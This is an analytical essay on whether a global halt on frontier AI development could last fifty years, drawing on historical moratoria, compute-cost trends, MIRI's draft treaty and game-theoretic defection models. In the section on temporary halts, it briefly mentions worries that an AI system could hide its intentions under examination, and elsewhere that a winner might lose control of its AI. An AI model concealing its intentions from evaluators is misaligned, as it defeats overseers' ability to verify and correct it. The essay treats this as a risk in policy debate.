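The social norms of a small profession can be enough to stop research in a field where little is being done. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, policymakers and the public tend to defer to what they take to be the official scientific view. A few hundred climate scientists could therefore deprive geoengineering of funding without any law against it. AI Impacts doubts this would work for AI, because many people have already built careers on it.

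Regulators also have stronger incentives to refuse than to approve. If a review board approves a trial and a volunteer dies, people blame the board, but nobody can name the patients who die because a vaccine came late. Researchers can't appeal against the board's decision, and if the study leads to an important discovery, the researchers get the credit rather than the board. AI Impacts thinks this is one reason officials can block a technology even when the delay costs billions. An AI regulator with the same incentives would probably be slow to end a halt.

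People remember accidents for a long time. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, yet the accident turned Germany and Italy against nuclear power, and opponents still cite it. AI Impacts can't tell how much such accidents cause opposition and how much they just give existing opponents a memorable example. After Chernobyl, many people concluded that nobody should build reactors, rather than that people should build safer ones.

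Finally, restraint can keep itself going by depriving an industry of practice. In many industries the cost $C$ of a product falls by a constant fraction each time the total quantity ever made, $Q$, doubles:

$$C(Q) = C_0 \left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b},$$

where $C_0$ is the cost at some earlier total $Q_0$ and $b$ sets how steep the fall is. Suppose each doubling cuts costs by a fifth. After five doublings the product costs about a third of what it did, but after one it still costs 80%. AI Impacts thinks reactors followed a curve like this until about 1970, when opposition and regulation interrupted it.

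This may explain why costs stayed high after the ninefold rise, but it can't explain the rise itself, because American companies were building dozens of reactors at the time. Bloomberg's *A Global Nuclear Power Renaissance Isn't Living Up to the Hype* (2026) describes the American and French industries as hollowed out by decades of stagnation. An AI halt that left existing models in use would have a weaker effect of this kind, since companies would keep learning how to run them cheaply.

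### Short moratoria and lasting ones

Some moratoria were temporary. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. About seven months later, researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to restart most of the work under safety rules. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a new review system. President Trump ordered another suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025.

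In both cases many scientists wanted to go back to work, and they had some idea what would satisfy the critics. Neither was true of human cloning. Safer methods would not satisfy people who think it wrong in itself, and few other people have much use for it. Since Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries have outlawed cloning a person, and nobody has credibly claimed to have done it.

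Germline editing, which changes the genes that a person's children will inherit, has a more mixed record. Many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did so anyway and announced the birth of twins in 2018. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and other scientists condemned him instead of following his example. The norm against the practice held, but American start-ups raised money in 2025 to research embryo editing, which could eventually put the norm under more pressure.

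The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests is the best example of restraint between rivals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and soon exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. In 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests everywhere except underground. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but no country has done so since.

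The treaty probably lasted longer than the informal moratorium because it restricted less. The signatories could keep improving their warheads through underground tests. Compliance was also easy to check, because fallout from an atmospheric test drifts across borders to where other countries can detect it.

### The ban that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Ten years later a senior scientist defected to Britain and described the programme, and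 in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it had existed.

The Soviet Union, a leading member of the Biological Weapons Convention, broke it for nearly two decades. The convention included no inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Talks about adding inspections collapsed in 2001. No government openly has a biological weapons programme today, but the US State Department has accused Russia of keeping one, which Russia denies.

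The United States closed its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 and apparently suffered no military disadvantage, largely because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that a state can cheat on a ban for a long time if nobody can inspect it, but it does not show that states which keep to such a ban necessarily lose.

### Does the record support fifty years?

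The table arranges these cases by duration, counting those still in force up to late 2026.

| What people held back from | How long | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | About 7 months | Yes, until scientists agreed on safety rules |
| Nuclear tests by three powers, 1958–61 | Just under 3 years | No, the Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US funding of some gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | About 3 years | Yes, until the government lifted it |
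| Pregnancies with edited embryos, practical since about 2015 | About 11 years | One known breach, in China |
| Cloning a person, since 1997 | 29 years | No confirmed breach |
| Publishing on geoengineering, 1974–2006 | About 32 years | Mostly, until one scientist broke the taboo |
| New reactors in the US, 1978–2013 | 35 years | Yes, mainly because of cost |
| Nuclear power in Italy, since 1990 | 36 years | Yes |
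| Atmospheric nuclear tests worldwide, since 1980 | 46 years | Yes |
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | 51 years | No, the Soviet Union cheated until about 1992 |
| Unrestricted challenge trials in the US, since 1974 | 52 years | Partly, since boards still approve some |
| Atmospheric tests by the US, Russia and Britain, since 1963 | 63 years | Yes |

Heninger concludes that most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. He thinks this is useful evidence about a pause of 100 years, but much weaker evidence about one of 1,000. He is right to be cautious about the longer period, but few of the cases were both global and 50 years long. American nuclear restraint was national and lasted 35 years. The ban on biological weapons is global and old enough, but a major power broke it. The halt to atmospheric nuclear testing comes closest, but governments gave up only one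 way of testing a weapon that they kept.

There is also a reason to think the record understates how long bans can last. Many of these restraints are still in force, so fifty years is their age so far and may not be their full lifespan. A crude rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turns ages into forecasts. If we have no reason to think we are seeing a ban near its beginning or its end, the chance that a ban now aged $t$ will last at least $T$ years in total is

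$$P(\text{total length} \geq T) = \frac{t}{T}.$$

By this rule, a ban that has lasted 50 years has a 50% chance of reaching 100 years and a 5% chance of reaching 1,000. The rule ignores everything we know about a particular ban, so these numbers are only a rough guide. A new ban on AI would also have to survive its first 50 years before they applied to it.

A few older cases lasted longer. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years, although historians dispute how strict they were. Japan was at peace and largely closed to foreigners for most of that time, and the arrangement did not last long after American warships arrived in 1853. For a halt lasting a thousand years, Heninger offers only a model of how institutions survive, in which each generation has to persuade the next that the institution is worth keeping.

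A bigger problem is that AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* began by searching for examples in which people had apparently resisted a technology. Such examples can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works. Ten successes would be a 50% success rate if there had been twenty serious attempts, but only 1% if there had been a thousand. An estimate of the success rate would have to include failures, such as the controls on printing and encryption that Mechanize's founders cite.

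The record may also be biased in the other direction, because historians can easily miss a weapon that never got past the design stage, or assume in hindsight that it would never have worked. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that history contains a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed or left unbuilt, though many had thought them inevitable. Nobody has counted both kinds of omission, so the record can't be used to reliably estimate the probability that an AI halt would last.

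In most cases where people gave up a technology for a long time, they also had a substitute. They could burn gas instead of splitting uranium, test bombs underground, run ordinary vaccine trials, or screen embryos instead of editing them. During an AI halt, existing models would be the substitute.

AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is that it is unclear who could have profited from the technologies. Cleaner air benefits everybody, so no electricity company can charge for it. It is unclear how much even Pfizer or Moderna would have gained from finishing their COVID-19 vaccines two months earlier, because demand was not changing that fast. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for much of what their models do, and few of the people who held back in these cases gave up anything close to the income that leading AI developers already earn.

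## Would a ban on AI wear out as training becomes cheaper?

The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests is about as easy to police today as it was in 1963, because every such explosion still scatters fallout. A ban on training powerful AI would probably get harder to police each year. The argument runs like this:

1. Training a frontier model now takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and fill buildings that are hard to hide.
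2. Few organisations can pay for this, so governments know whom to watch.
3. Every year chips do more calculations per dollar, and better methods need fewer calculations to reach the same result.
4. The cost of training a model with any given ability therefore keeps falling, until a small company can pay for it and eventually a hobbyist can.
5. To enforce the ban, inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers, and there are far too many of them.

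More efficient training can also weaken a ban even if everyone obeys it. Suppose training methods became three times as efficient each year and nobody lowered the House bill's limit of 10²⁵ operations. After three years, a legal run just under the limit would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations today.

### Barnett's version of 2023

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued against an indefinite halt on the grounds that cheaper computing would undermine it. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he reasoned that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million at the time. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, he wrote,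 ordinary progress might bring it back down within a decade.

Methods were improving faster than hardware. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, later Barnett's co-founders, had estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Barnett warned that this figure was very uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the same estimate in its forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, with an 80% interval equivalent to halving times of five to fifteen months. It also warns that progress towards transformative AI may be slower than in computer vision.

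Barnett thought there was a 10–50% chance that society would impose indefinite restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. But he argued that keeping them in place for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP refers to what should be possible in principle. Nobody in 2023 knew how to train a human-level system with so little compute, and we can't infer from his argument how long it would take to find out.

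### How many years would a ban have?

A simple formula gives the time until a forbidden training run becomes affordable:

$$\text{years until affordable} = \frac{\log_2(\text{starting cost} / \text{budget})}{\text{cost halvings per year}}$$

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and the people who want to break the ban have $1 million. The cost has to fall a thousandfold, which takes about ten halvings. If chips halve in price every 2.5 years, hardware contributes 0.4 halvings a year. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they contribute log₂ 3, or about 1.6, for a total of about 2 halvings a year. The table also gives the time until the run costs $1,000, roughly the price of a laptop.

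| Assumption | Halvings a year | Years to $1 million | Years to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only hardware improves | 0.4 | 25 | 50 |
| Methods also improve threefold a year | 2.0 | 5 | 10 |
| Hardware as before, halving rate for methods falls to a tenth | 0.56 | 18 | 36 |
| Both halving rates fall to a tenth | 0.2 | 50 | 100 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the starting cost is a round number, nobody has measured how much a ban would slow research, and real rates fluctuate. But the table does show that better training methods weaken a ban more than cheaper chips do. If methods keep improving at their past rate, a ban that relies on the cost of training would last about five years. If they nearly stop improving, it would last closer to twenty, even though chips keep getting cheaper.

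At Barnett's own rates, the same fall would take about six years, and an elevenfold rise in hardware prices would add only about two more. That is much less than the few decades he conceded a halt might last, so he was either being generous or expected progress to slow.

### How fast are methods improving?

The threefold rate comes from a study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates are higher, and all are very uncertain.

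Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to solve a measurement problem. Models soon get nearly full marks on any given benchmark, or standard test, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. They took 179 models and 38 benchmarks and used the overlaps between them to put every model on one scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability, $C$, depends on its training compute, $F$, in this way:

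$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ measures how much extra compute helps and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b / k}$. The central estimates were 0.297 for $\Delta b$ and 0.168 for $k$, which give a factor of about 6 a year.

This estimate depends heavily on $k$, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The second generation alone implies about 4× a year, and the third about 20×. The full range is 1×, which means no progress, to 50×. When they instead followed the models with the best methods, whatever their ability, they got about 9×, with a range of 3–40×.

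They also estimated that, on their scale, the best models would still gain about 0.3 points a year from better methods if training compute stopped growing. This estimate is also rough, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points. The best models have been gaining about 0.55 points a year, so a cap that froze compute but left research alone might preserve more than half the present speed.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. The median across ability levels was 16× a year. An average weighted towards the levels the author trusted most was 60×, which means the compute needed halved every two months.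 His overall guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2–200×. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors, questioned how much such methods can show but agreed that 3× is too low for this kind of progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and settles on 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2–50×. It treats that figure as tentative and calls the evidence shoddy. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models, and one such line implied progress of 30,000× a year. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Still, several different approaches all suggest rapid progress, and the review argues that this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

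If the cost of training fell 10× a year, the billion-dollar run in the example would cost $1 million after three years. At 2× a year it would take about ten years, and at 50× less than two. So if research continued at its present speed, a ban that relied only on the cost of training might not last a decade.

However, MIRI's figures measure how quickly others catch up with existing models, which is easier than surpassing them. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an older model called BERT for about 3% of the compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, and if a halt worked, there would be no model to distil from beyond the level AI had reached when the halt began. The fastest estimates therefore indicate how soon today's best abilities could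 become cheap, but they are a poor guide to how soon people could afford to train something better than any existing model, which is what a halt is supposed to prevent.

### Would methods keep improving under a ban?

Defenders of a halt reply that these rates could fall. They come from years in which AI companies hired thousands of researchers, bought more chips every year and expected large profits. A ban would end most of that, because nobody could legally use the research in a large model. Nuclear reactor design is a rough precedent, since some of the newest reactors still follow designs from the 1960s.

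Much of the improvement credited to better algorithms may come from better data, which is expensive to produce. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for their models, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Few people would pay for new data during a ban, but anyone who had a copy of existing data could keep using it.

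Researchers also need large training runs to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small models and then disappoint in large ones. Other ideas help only large models. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and later. A researcher limited to small models during a halt might try the right idea, see no benefit and give up.

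The best direct evidence on this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than half. Because the improvements overlapped, their combined gain was only 7.9×, rather than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding other published improvements, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

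They found most of the rest by comparing models of different sizes. The leading design for language models was a network called an LSTM until 2017, and has been the transformer since then. To match the transformer, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute at a modest level of performance and 29 times as much at a better level, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. When they extended this trend to the large runs of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data.

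If this is right, methods improved much more slowly for small models than the usual figures imply. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5× a year. At that rate, the cost of the billion-dollar run would take ten years to fall to $1 million, twice as long as at 3× a year.

I would not rely on that number, though, and neither should a government. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extended the results to 10²³, a hundred thousand times as much. Their "small" runs were also very small. In 2023, Barnett's $1 million already bought about 10²⁴ FLOP, a million times as much as their largest runs used. The training runs that would undermine a ban are therefore in the range where they think the gains were large. Their result is more reassuring about hobbyists with ordinary computers than about companies with a million dollars.

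There is also some evidence against putting too much weight on scale. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Ho and colleagues assumed that the gains are the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. Nobody has publicly repeated Gundlach's comparisons with much larger models, which would be the obvious experiment.

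I think a ban on large training runs would slow research a good deal, but perhaps not to a tenth of its present rate. Researchers could still use existing models, run small experiments and share what they found. A ban that also limited research would slow it more.

### The few companies that make the chips

Hardware is easier to control than ideas because so few companies can make it. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, lists three monopolies in *The Feasibility of a Pause*. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan is the only company that can manufacture the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States is the only one that designs the most advanced processors for AI.

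The last two claims are slightly too strong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, gives a more careful account. It puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI processors at around 90%. Most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips.

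That is still a very short list of places to inspect. A ban could therefore also slow the fall in hardware prices, which the first three rows of the table treat as fixed. Chips get cheaper because these companies keep designing better ones, and governments could tell them to stop.

Controlling the factories does not affect chips that people already own. These wear out or become obsolete, usually within a few years, but until then anyone who has enough of them can train a model. Scher and colleagues therefore reject monitoring only new chips. Even if new production soon far exceeded the old stock, they argue, the danger would come from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They also expect chips to spread and the bottlenecks to ease the longer governments wait.

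### MIRI's draft agreement

Proposals for a treaty with a cap on compute go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft of November 2025 is more useful here because its authors designed it with erosion in mind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tried to bring in every other country. Its main limits are these:

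- **Training.** Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Smaller ones would stay free.
- **Existing chips.** Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.
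- **New chips.** Inspectors would follow every AI chip from the factory to the facility where its owner installs it. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the coalition could limit total output.
- **Research.** Countries would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on ways to train it outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

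The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about three times as much, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. The House bill's limit is ten times higher. Scher and colleagues chose a low number partly as a buffer, because they expect methods to keep improving for a while. If methods improve 3× a year, a limit ten times lower stays effective for about two years longer.

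The cap is also set at the level Barnett thought would one day be enough for human-level AI. If he was right, it would prevent such a system only until someone discovered how to build one within the cap, which is why the limits on research are the most important part of the draft.

Under a limit of 16 chips, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, on realistic but optimistic assumptions. According to the draft, a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. At 1,000 chips it is unclear, and below 100 it may become quite difficult. A limit of 16 is therefore already close to the smallest that inspectors could enforce. But if methods improve threefold a year, the largest group of chips that can safely go unwatched also shrinks threefold a year, from 16 to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three.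 If each threefold improvement took ten times as long, the limit would take about 25 years to reach one chip.

Scher and his co-authors say they dislike restricting research and that doing so is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because few people do the work that matters. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

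These numbers are encouraging only if today's experts are the only people to worry about. By the draft's estimate, millions or even tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Most of them couldn't improve on the work of the leading companies, but over several decades some might.

The draft's precedents are also mixed. In one, the United States used arms-export rules to restrict strong encryption until 1996, which Mechanize's founders count as a failure. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show such measures are possible, but not that they achieve their aim.

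### Where the draft could still fail

Steady improvement in methods would at least give warning, because inspectors could watch what models trained with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP can do and lower the limits as those models improve. A sudden advance is more dangerous. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. An advance of that size would let two chips do the work of sixteen, and a small group might achieve it unnoticed. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start, in which case controlling chips would not help much.

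A newer problem is that AI models might do the forbidden research themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. That judgement is more than a year old, and the best models now solve open problems in mathematics. If the models left in use during a halt could also find better training methods, stopping the human researchers would slow progress less than assumed in the reply above. Checking what people use existing models for is also much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. However, AI models doing research would lack large training runs too. Epoch AI expects a shortage of training compute to hold them back, though it considers the evidence shaky.

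According to the draft agreement, it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written. The draft says a halt might need to last for decades, but that keeping the agreement going for as long as necessary may not be practical. In the table, a halt can last fifty years only if progress in both chips and methods falls to a tenth of its present rate. The draft restricts research on both, but the limits on training would still have to come down from time to time. The head of the coalition's technical body could, acting alone, lower them for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council on which the United States and China would each have a veto.

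## Would governments and companies keep a halt in force?

Even if inspectors could find every large group of chips, a halt would last only if governments kept paying for inspections and punishing offenders through recessions, changes of leadership and unrelated disputes. Many people expect a halt to collapse within a few years because the reward for breaking it would be so large. But governments might instead find a halt hard to end, even one they had meant to be short.

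### The gain from breaking a halt

Barnett compares an AI halt to international efforts to tax capital. Governments generally want a high minimum tax rate, since otherwise money flows to wherever the rate is lowest. Yet tax havens have survived several attempts to get rid of them, because each haven gains from the money it attracts. Barnett thinks countries would be much more tempted to break an AI halt, because AI could do the work of an enormous number of extra people. He wrote in 2023 that a country that did so might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined.

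He is right that a shared interest in a rule doesn't give each country a reason to obey it. But a country can become a tax haven by changing its laws, whereas it would need thousands of chips from a handful of factories to develop frontier AI. Other governments have put up with tax havens, which cost them revenue but don't threaten their survival. They would have much more reason to act against a country that was about to overtake them. A small country would therefore find it harder to defect from an AI halt than from a tax agreement. The comparison with tax havens fits the United States and China better, because both already have large AI companies and neither is easy to punish.

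Heninger doubts that research would move to whichever country allowed it. He points out that most of an industry's innovation comes from one or a few cities, and that a new cluster needs investors, educated workers, the rule of law and the prospect of profit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective. American law can also apply to people who leave. Sam Bankman-Fried moved himself and his cryptocurrency exchange to the Bahamas and still stood trial in an American court. This argument is good for countries that have no AI industry yet, but weaker for China, which already has one.

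Heninger also argued that policymakers don't know AI would make them rich, only that somebody is telling them so, as promoters of other technologies have done before. That was a better reason to expect restraint in 2023 than it is now. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, President Trump called AI the biggest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A leader who believes this will expect to give up a lot by holding back.

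How long a halt lasts also depends on how many countries or companies are able to break it. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of doing so in any year, and they decide independently. The chance that all $n$ of them comply for $T$ years is

$$P = 0.98^{\,nT}.$$

If each possible defector independently has a 2% chance of breaking the halt each year, a halt with two possible defectors has a 67% chance of lasting ten years and a 13% chance of lasting fifty. With ten possible defectors, it has a 13% chance of lasting ten years and almost no chance of lasting fifty. The 2% is invented, and one breach need not end a halt, since the other countries might stop the offender. But the calculation shows that cheaper training would weaken a halt politically as well as technically, because it would increase the number of possible defectors.

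### Is halting a losing strategy?

The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* goes further than Barnett and argues that no rational country would halt, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was.

The argument starts from the folk theorem in game theory, which shows that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without an enforcer if they care enough about the future. Anyone who cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation tomorrow. The essay uses this to explain why the Cold War never became a nuclear war. A race to superintelligence could be different because it could have a final winner. Beyond some level of ability, the leader's AI might improve so fast that nobody else could catch up. The others would then give in, and nobody could punish the leader for cheating.

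The essay also assumes that nobody can verify compliance. Everyone would know about a nuclear attack within minutes, but a forbidden research project might look like ordinary software development, or even safety research, until it crossed the threshold.

A simple model shows how much depends on these two assumptions. Let $S$ be the value to a country of carrying on under the halt, $V$ the value of winning, $L$ the penalty if others catch it cheating, and $q$ the chance that it wins before they do. If its rivals are complying, cheating pays on average when

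$$qV + (1-q)(S-L) > S, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{L}{V - S + L}.$$

Suppose $S$ is 100, $L$ is 200 and $V$ is 1,000. The country then gains by cheating if it has more than an 18% chance of success. If inspections cut that chance to 5%, it does better by complying.

The result also changes if the winner may lose control of what it has built. A reader of the essay raised this objection, pointing out that the AI itself might win, in which case the country that cheated would lose along with everybody else. If losing control is worth 0 to that country, the figures become:

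| Chance that the winner loses control | Average value of winning | Chance of success needed before cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 18% |
| 50% | 500 | 33% |
| 80% | 200 | 67% |
| 90% | 100 | Cheating never pays |

At a 90% risk, the country would gain nothing by cheating even if nobody could catch it. It would also have less to fear from a rival that cheated first, because racing to beat the rival would probably end just as badly.

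The essay, however, assumes that the value of winning is astronomically large. If it were 1,000,000, a country that expected a 90% chance of losing control would still cheat for a 0.2% chance of success. But anyone who values winning that highly should presumably consider human extinction a similarly large loss. If the gain and the loss are equally large, a 50% chance of losing control reduces the expected gain to zero.

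The essay itself uses a rule called minimax regret instead of averages, because it holds that no government can know the probabilities. For each option, a government works out the most it could lose compared with the option that would have been best in hindsight, then picks the option for which this loss is smallest. A government that halts might discover that its rival has secretly won, which the essay counts as a loss of roughly $V$. One that cheats risks only sanctions or a military strike, so by this rule it should cheat. The essay concedes that a penalty as bad as nuclear war might change the answer. Losing control of the AI could change it too, because cheating carries the largest possible regret if extinction would be worse than victory would be good.

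The essay also goes too far in calling halting "dominated". In game theory, an option is dominated if some alternative does at least as well whatever happens. A country that cheats on a halt and suffers sanctions would have done better to comply, so complying isn't dominated.

In a reply to the reader, the essay's author agreed that factories and data centres are much easier to check than software, but doubted that limiting computing power would reliably limit what AI can do. The author also expected that the country most likely to break a halt would be the one least worried about safety. This is a serious problem because the figures in the table depend on what each government believes, and one capable government that thinks the risk is low may be enough to end a halt.

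Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, doubted that anyone could persuade every government of the danger, particularly within three to ten years. Manheim was less pessimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected countries to support a halt partly to preserve the status quo, in which nobody gets an overwhelming advantage.

### Why a temporary halt might not end

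Barnett opposed an indefinite halt, but he thought governments might well impose one. He saw three ways it could happen:

- They could forbid advanced AI by law, as many countries have forbidden human cloning.
- They could announce a temporary halt and then extend it, as Germany did with its three-month moratorium on older reactors.
- They could write rules so strict that development stopped in practice, as American nuclear construction did.

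Barnett's estimate of 10–50% covers all of these together. It is the chance that governments will impose indefinite restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, not the chance that a halt will last once it has begun. Barnett defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost of less than $25 for an hour's worth of thinking. If such systems would otherwise have arrived in 2035, the restrictions would have to hold them off until after 2045. Weaker AI could keep improving in the meantime, so a severe slowdown might qualify. Barnett gave no calculation for the estimate, and it doesn't cover the chance of a fifty-year delay.

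Barnett expected a temporary halt to continue partly because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. Many people who worry about AI fear that a system could hide its intentions even under close examination. If companies had to prove that a system wasn't doing this, Barnett doubted they could do it in decades, let alone six months. A government could ask for less than proof, but saying no would usually be safer for its officials, as it is for medical review boards.

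The compute overhang might also make governments reluctant to end a halt. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, because most proposals for a pause left hardware research alone. Developers would then have

$$2^{10/2.5} = 16$$

times as much computing power for their money after ten years, and 256 times as much after twenty. The longer the halt lasted, the bigger the jump when it ended, and a government that could see this coming might prefer to extend the halt again. It could try to avoid the jump by lifting the restrictions gradually, though Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this carefully. Limits on chip production, like those in MIRI's draft agreement, would also make the overhang smaller.

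A halt would gain supporters who wanted it for reasons other than the original fear. Barnett mentions people afraid of losing their jobs and people who prefer things as they are. Agencies that enforce a halt would also have staff and budgets to protect. These groups could keep the law in place after the original fear had faded, especially if ending the halt required a new vote. Under the House bill, for example, the pause would continue if Congress failed to fund the new department.

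In a 2026 paper on the best time to launch superintelligence, Bostrom considers how a pause could become permanent. People may give much more weight to immediate downsides than to ones even a short time away. They could then postpone restarting AI development each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Decision-makers with consistent preferences could also keep extending a pause. They are rarely very old or very ill, so they have less to gain personally from medical advances that AI might bring soon, and can wait a few decades. By then, a new group of healthy people would be in charge and could make the same choice.

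Bostrom thinks competition between countries or companies would probably prevent such endless postponement. He is more worried about a world with one dominant developer, or with an international body that has wide discretion over when to restart. How long a halt lasts would depend on who imposed it. If only the leading company stops, its pause ends when a competitor catches up, and Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months. A government can make everyone in its country stop for longer. He expects a government halt to become permanent more often if it follows a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it as a technical precaution. A strict global ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could no longer continue elsewhere and put pressure on those who had stopped.

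The same reasoning suggests that a halt covering only some countries would end early. Belrose argued that political pressure to lift the halt would grow as other countries caught up, limiting how long it could last. Manheim also doubted that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once everybody agreed it no longer mattered. A halt covering every country would be much harder to arrange, but governments might find it hard to end even if they wanted to.

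### Would it take a police state?

Barnett and Belrose both argued that a lasting halt would need something close to a world government. Any country outside it could develop AI alone, so the members would have to persuade every country to join or force it to, perhaps by war. As training became cheaper, they would also have to monitor ordinary computers. Barnett illustrated this with Bostrom's thought experiment in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar whose cameras and microphones send everything to a monitoring centre. He argued that a halt would fail in the long run without such surveillance, though he didn't claim that supporters of a pause wanted it. He added that even after such a halt ended, the habits of a police state might survive, as the political culture of East Germany partly did.

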